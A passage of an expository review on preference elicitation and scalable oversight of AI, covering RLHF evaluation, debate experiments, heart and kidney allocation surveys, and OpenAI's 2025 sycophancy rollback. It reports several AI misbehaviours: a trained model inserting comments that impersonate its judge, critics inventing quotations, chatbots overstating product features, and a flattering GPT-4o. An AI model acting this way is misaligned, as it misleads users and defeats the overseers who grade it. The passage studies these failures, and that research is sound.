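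In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported a serious problem in the code for the story task. During training, the code cut each story to roughly a tenth of its usual length. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. So the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

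The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give both models the information they need. They are better evidence about training that can reward only how convincing an answer sounds, as is the case whenever nobody can see the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because Wen's language model was usually guessing too, whereas a system that ran a nursing home would know about the sedation.

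### Rating after the consequences

One remedy is to show raters what happened before they give their rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers and can see a table of product features that they can't. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the chatbot claims that two of them do, the shopper will be pleased until the television arrives and turns out not to have it.

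In the standard version of the training, a rater scored the conversation as soon as the shopper had made a decision. In the hindsight version, a language model first simulated what happened after the purchase, and the rater took this into account. A language model also played the shopper and the rater in both versions, so no people took part in the training. Then 200 people tried the finished chatbots:

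| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the facts (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The utility scale assigns 1 to buying the cheapest suitable item, 0 to buying nothing and −1 to buying an unsuitable item. The first row of the table is the most worrying because people liked the two chatbots equally well until they learned what they had bought. Collecting more immediate ratings therefore wouldn't have revealed which chatbot was better.

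A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can improve its score by raising the shopper's hopes. Hindsight removes this incentive because the simulator sets the television's resolution regardless of what the chatbot claimed. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even if the AI system's own world-model produces the simulation and makes mistakes.

The mistakes still matter for other reasons. A delivery is easy to simulate when a table lists every television's resolution. If the town's voters watched a simulation of the waste store in the year 5000, nobody would gain by describing the containers too favorably, but the voters would be rating the simulator's forecast of corrosion.

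### What raters believe about the system

Raters who don't see the results have to imagine them, and what they imagine depends on how capable they think the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* tests this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one clip of faster driving that left less room for error and one of slower, safer driving.

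The people who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we repeatedly picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crash would be more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the car drive well. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so we can't tell which video did more to change preferences. The researchers dropped many participants for failing attention checks, leaving 46 in each group, and analysed only the answers that people were extremely confident about. This is decent evidence that beliefs about a system affect preferences, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

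The experiment doesn't show which group gave better answers, because that depends on how well the car will drive after training. The same paper tests this with simulated raters and an agent that walks across a grid with a cliff. When the agent never moved at random, raters who knew this trained it to an average return of 7.9, while raters who thought it did so 30% of the time trained it to 1.7. When it moved at random half the time, raters who assumed it never did taught it to walk too close to the edge. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested.

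They recommend showing raters unfiltered examples of what the system currently does, and warn that someone could use hand-picked examples to steer the ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and presents training and interfaces that lead people to answer as the learning formula assumes. The aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. This could help a learner avoid mistaking means for ends, but it gives the interface's designer the same kind of influence that the people who wrote the Alaska questionnaire had.

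### Hearing both sides

An AI system might also help people judge what they can't check. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an early test in which judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read in full. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read it, and 74% of the time after consulting just one. When AI systems argued instead of people, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. Consultancy with AI systems did comparatively well partly because the systems of the time were bad at arguing for wrong answers.

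Later systems are more persuasive. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The AI advisers could cite scientific sources. Across 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultancy average changed little because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Judges who started with the wrong answer ended up right 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, but those who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it. People mostly followed the adviser, and a second adviser who disagreed made them harder to mislead.

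*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and less familiar topics, such as mirror life. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

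The debate result is less impressive than it looks. The judges started below 50%, so guessing at random would also have raised their accuracy, by about nine points. The percentages imply that this group had 92 judges, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about ten points either way and makes it hard to distinguish from guessing. The study by Rahman and colleagues is stronger evidence that debate helps people, because its judges started well above 50% and still improved.

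Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judges' votes. When several people voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to more confident voters, the share of correct group decisions rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The most confident 28% of judgements were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements.

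### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues tried this with the same debates and got mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

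Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for results like these. In their experiments, a strong model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A second copy of the model sometimes acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved a score that averages how well the judge recognised right answers and wrong ones:

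| Stronger model and judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |

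The critic helped a lot both where the gap between the models was widest and where it was narrowest, so the size of the gap doesn't explain the pattern. The benefit depended on two other conditions: the critic had to be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge had to check the criticism instead of taking the critic's word for it. The gpt-oss judge fell far short on the second condition. It had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

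Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. A single written critique may therefore be enough, and it takes less work than a debate. The paper cites earlier research in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws.

Judging is harder during training, because the system being trained keeps searching for the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether its answers were right. They used the true answers only to measure progress. With no critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and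 these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training.

Adding a critic, trained at the same time, raised peak accuracy to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered a bit under half of the difference. More importantly, accuracy with the critic then stayed near its peak. Developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

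These benefits depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting it to 150 words, but such a limit could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to be honest made no difference, because it was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

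Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The system exploited this judge sooner, and the critic began to make up quotations. Letting the first model reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique. This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies are useless. The results may differ because Elasky and colleagues' critics had not been trained to win, so there were fewer false accusations to answer.

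The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lowered them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. The comparison covers only one pair of advisers.

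Much wider gaps in capability between overseer and overseen system have mostly been studied through models and extrapolation. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the results of contests between AI systems. They estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system that would win about ten in eleven general comparisons with its overseer, and less often against a stronger one.

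### Only questions with known answers

To score a judge, an experimenter has to know the right answer. Careful readers had already settled the questions about the stories, and a table listed the features of every television. These facts were hidden from the rater, just as the sedation is hidden from the daughter, but somebody else could look them up. No experiment can score judges on whether the town's containers will leak in the year 5000, because nobody can look up that answer.

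Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. say it is unknown whether their results will carry over to tasks without checkable answers. There are reasons to doubt that they will. A critic of a program can point to an input that makes it crash, and the judge can work through that input. A critic of the waste store can likewise point to a mistake in the corrosion estimates, but if both sides use the same data and neither has made a mistake, the judge has nothing left to check. Friedl et al. also proved that good results on checkable questions can't rule out a system that simulates its evaluator.

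In most of these experiments, the researchers also decided in advance what participants should want. Liang and colleagues told participants which features they needed in a television, and the judges in the debates only had to find the true answer.

The study of the self-driving car is an exception because it measured how preferences changed, which researchers can do without knowing which preferences are right. Researchers could do the same in the town by showing half of the voters a film about a leaking container. They would learn how much the film changed the vote, but not which half voted more wisely.

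## Preference elicitation in working systems, from organ allocation to chatbots

Unlike an experimenter, who can pick questions with known answers, a transplant network has to make decisions without knowing the right answers. A donated heart lasts less than about four hours outside the body, and more than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, far more than donors can supply. The network therefore needs rules that settle in advance who comes first. The current US rules for adult hearts sort patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. Within each tier, whoever has waited longest comes first.

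### Asking about patients or about results

The United States now ranks patients waiting for a lung transplant by a score that adds up weighted attributes, such as medical urgency and distance from the donor. Anyone can help choose the weights by comparing two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and saying which should matter more if everything else is equal.

Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Suppose a nurse answers that distance should matter more than blood type. She may want organs to arrive in better condition, or local donations to help local patients. She may also not know that patients with blood type O are harder to match. Her answer combines what she wants with a forecast of what the rule will do, and the forecast may be wrong. Zilberstein and colleagues would rather ask her what results the whole system should have, and let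 a computer search for a policy that produces them.

### Forty questions about hearts

With advice from clinicians, they chose six results for heart transplants:

- the average number of years of life gained per donated heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
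- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels

Each question showed two imaginary sets of results. In one example, option B gained 0.7 more years per heart than option A and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it had 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from distressed communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

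The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six results, because without some structure like this the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of objectives. In the first of its two phases, which lasts up to 30 questions, the computer discards weights that don't fit the answers. This narrows the possibilities quickly but can stall before the weights are precise.

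The computer then looks for the person's favourite among millions of imaginary results, built so that the favourite reveals the weights. With two objectives, for example, the options would be the points on the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, and someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 would like the point (0.8, 0.6) best. The person compares enough options to sort a small sample, and the computer discards every option that this ordering shows to be no better than the best one in the sample. If the answers are consistent, this is certain to find the weights to the chosen precision.

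The 26 people who finished the survey answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 gave up, after about eight questions on average. The survey went to members of academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Patients on the waiting list and the people who gave up might weigh the results differently.

Everyone who finished then answered ten more randomly chosen questions. The learned weights predicted 80% of the answers in which people expressed a preference. The figure rises to 94% if wrong predictions count as correct when the weights put the two options within 0.1 of each other.

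Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing, so Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models could use these explanations to make better predictions. Given a person's earlier answers and explanations, the models correctly predicted 65% to 73% of the new answers. Adding the learned weights raised the best result to 79.2%, still below the 82.3% that the weights achieved alone. That gap is only four answers out of 130, and two of the three language models were small. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system needs people's reasons to extend their rankings to new cases. The experiment is a weak test of that idea, because every new question involved the same six results as the earlier ones.

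To combine the participants' utilities, the researchers put everyone's weights on a common scale and averaged them. Years of life gained had an average weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list had 0.28, and distance had the lowest, at 0.04. Participants disagreed a lot about some criteria. Transplants for patients who are hard to match had an average weight of 0.10 but a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about them far more than the rest did.

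### What the scores measure

The researchers then trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to the average weights. It learned from the choices that a planner with perfect foresight would have made between January and March 2019. They tested it in a simulation built from the real donors and patients of the following nine months:

| | Current rules | Most predicted years gained first | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
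|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival for a year without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
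| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Utility as a share of the best possible | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last row scores every policy using the participants' average weights. The 0.95 therefore shows that the computer is good at delivering what 26 people asked for, but it doesn't measure whether they asked for the right things. The current rules were bound to score lower, since nobody designed them to maximise this score.

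Even so, the case for the optimised policy depends little on the exact weights. It does better than the current rules on five of the six results and worse only on distance, so someone would have to care a lot about distance to prefer them. For the same reason, the survey contributed less than the ratios suggest. A policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain scores 0.92 without any survey data. The main benefit of using all six weights is a higher transplant rate for the two disadvantaged groups.

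A more serious doubt concerns the years of life gained, which account for most of the improvement. Nobody can observe this gain, because it depends on how long a recipient would have lived without the heart. The estimates come from statistical models fitted to about 60,000 transplants and 120,000 waits. If the models overestimate the benefit for some kind of patient, the policy will send more hearts to those patients, and a score based on the same estimates won't reveal the mistake.

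The policy also ignores anything that is not among the six results. For example, none of them covers recipients' ages, and a policy designed to add years of life will tend to favour the young. So far the policy has run only in simulation, while the US reviews its rules for allocating hearts.

### The same question ten times

Weights from one survey are a poor basis for policy if people would answer differently next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's answers about who should get a kidney stay the same over time. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney available. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout varied so that participants would be less likely to notice.

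In one difficult pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. The answers split 53 to 47.

In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their own more common answer 12–14% of the time on the three difficult pairs and at most 1% of the time on the three easy pairs. Someone who tossed a coin for each of twenty answers would do so about 41% of the time, so participants were far from choosing at random. The smaller study, with 19 people, had only one pair on which participants substantially disagreed, and they changed their answers to it about 10% of the time.

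People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. They wavered most when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Even when a participant is indifferent between two patients, the choice could matter a great deal to the patients. Close calls also reveal the most about a person's weights, so an efficient method has to rely on the least stable answers. Zilberstein and colleagues' method worked fairly well with noisy answers in simulation, but they didn't ask their participants the same questions again on another day.

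Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models of two sessions by the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. The small gap exaggerates how inconsistent people are with themselves, because the models used to compare different people drew on up to ten times as many answers as the single-session models and so contained less noise. Even a simulated participant who always followed the same rules reached only 89% agreement between sessions.

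The participants were mostly American and had nothing at stake, but other research on kidneys has produced similar findings. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes hesitation and disagreement as pervasive, even in controlled experiments. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) draws on twenty interviews with members of the public to question whether people have the stable, well-defined moral preferences that these methods assume. One remedy, proposed in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), is to question people repeatedly over time, so that settled views count for more than passing ones.

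The kidney studies also show that questions about system-wide results can miss judgements about what individual patients deserve. In Boerstler and colleagues' smaller study, the patients differed in how much they used to drink and in how many serious crimes they had committed. Someone who ranks a heavy drinker last may simply think he deserves the kidney less, without aiming at any overall result, and a table of survival rates gives her no way to say so. Many people would be glad to keep that judgement out of the rules, but if the table leaves it out, whoever chose the rows has made that decision for her.

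### Thumbs up in April 2025

Chatbot companies mostly collect preferences one reply at a time. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made its chatbot too flattering. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific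 test for flattery and decided to trust the users.

A thumbs up records how a reply seems at the time. If a man writes that he is going to resign and the chatbot tells him this is brave, he may well give the reply a thumbs up. It could take him months to find out whether resigning was a good idea, and he is unlikely to go back and change his rating. Similarly, the shoppers were happy with a chatbot's advice until they learned what they had bought. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

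OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake and contains no figures. Several changes went into the update at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But the episode is good evidence that a model can do well in a trial with real users and still have to be withdrawn soon after release. The flattery was also unusually easy to see, and OpenAI noticed it within days of the release, partly from users' feedback. If the model had instead been slightly too optimistic about medical treatments, users might never have noticed.

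OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its launch process and said that it would block a launch over bad behaviour even if the trial results looked good. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help with the man who resigned, provided he still uses the chatbot and connects his regret with its advice, but it would help less with someone who is content because he never learns what better advice would have done for him.

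### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also ask people for rules instead of ratings. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge its own answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of anonymous raters.

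Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest guidelines for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote these as principles, and trained a model on them. Anthropic compared this model with one that differed only in using the company's own constitution, and the two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics.

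Training on the public's principles didn't make the model less capable, but mathematics tests don't measure whether it behaved as the voters wanted. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that voting also applies the majority's principles to everyone. Voters who agree that a chatbot should be honest might still disagree about whether it should tell a frightened patient her chances before she asks.

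OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by asking about examples. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read at least five prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. They didn't have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same replies by applying the document, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than the document. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

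In one version of the process, a researcher then turned the rankings of replies into proposed changes to the general rules, and in another an AI model did. The researcher could infer, for instance, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the AI model missed. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

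OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit public input with several improvements to two sections of the Model Spec in September 2025. According to LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

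OpenAI's refusal involves an outcome that participants can't judge by ranking single replies. A participant who reads one tailored political message may see only a helpful reply, but the danger comes from somebody sending millions of them. OpenAI had good reason to consider this danger, but the refusal also means that the public's preferences took effect only where the company had no objection. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is investing in public feedback of this kind, but its release notes for the next three updates, up to August 2026, don't mention any.

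In a follow-up to the same study, OpenAI looked at how participants had rated features of a possible reply from −10 to 10, where a negative number meant that the chatbot should avoid the feature. These ratings give some indication of how strongly people felt, but adding them up, like averaging the weights for hearts, requires different people's numbers to be on a common scale.

### Six results or an open-ended list

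Forty questions were enough for allocating donor hearts because experts had already reduced the outcome to six numbers, and hardly anyone would want fewer years of life or more deaths on the waiting list. Participants only had to say how much each number mattered. Nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot that advises people on tax, grief and computer code. People also disagree about whether some behaviors are desirable. Some want a chatbot that will write erotica and others want one that will refuse, so giving more weight to either behavior makes the chatbot worse for somebody.

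Transplant researchers can also use records going back to 1987 to simulate how a new policy would have worked in a past year, before it affects any patients. A chatbot company can give a new model old users' questions, but it can't find out what those users would have done with the new answers. It has to release the model to some users and wait, and its trials may end before the important results appear.

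A chatbot with a narrow job is closer to the heart allocation case. If a hospital used one only to book appointments, its patients could probably agree on a short list of results that matter, such as waiting times and missed appointments, and the hospital could measure all of them. The town with the nuclear waste is in between. Its voters might agree that cost, jobs and leaks are what matter, and asking each voter forty questions might be enough to learn how to weigh them. But nobody can test the plan against past results, because no other waste store has three thousand years of records.
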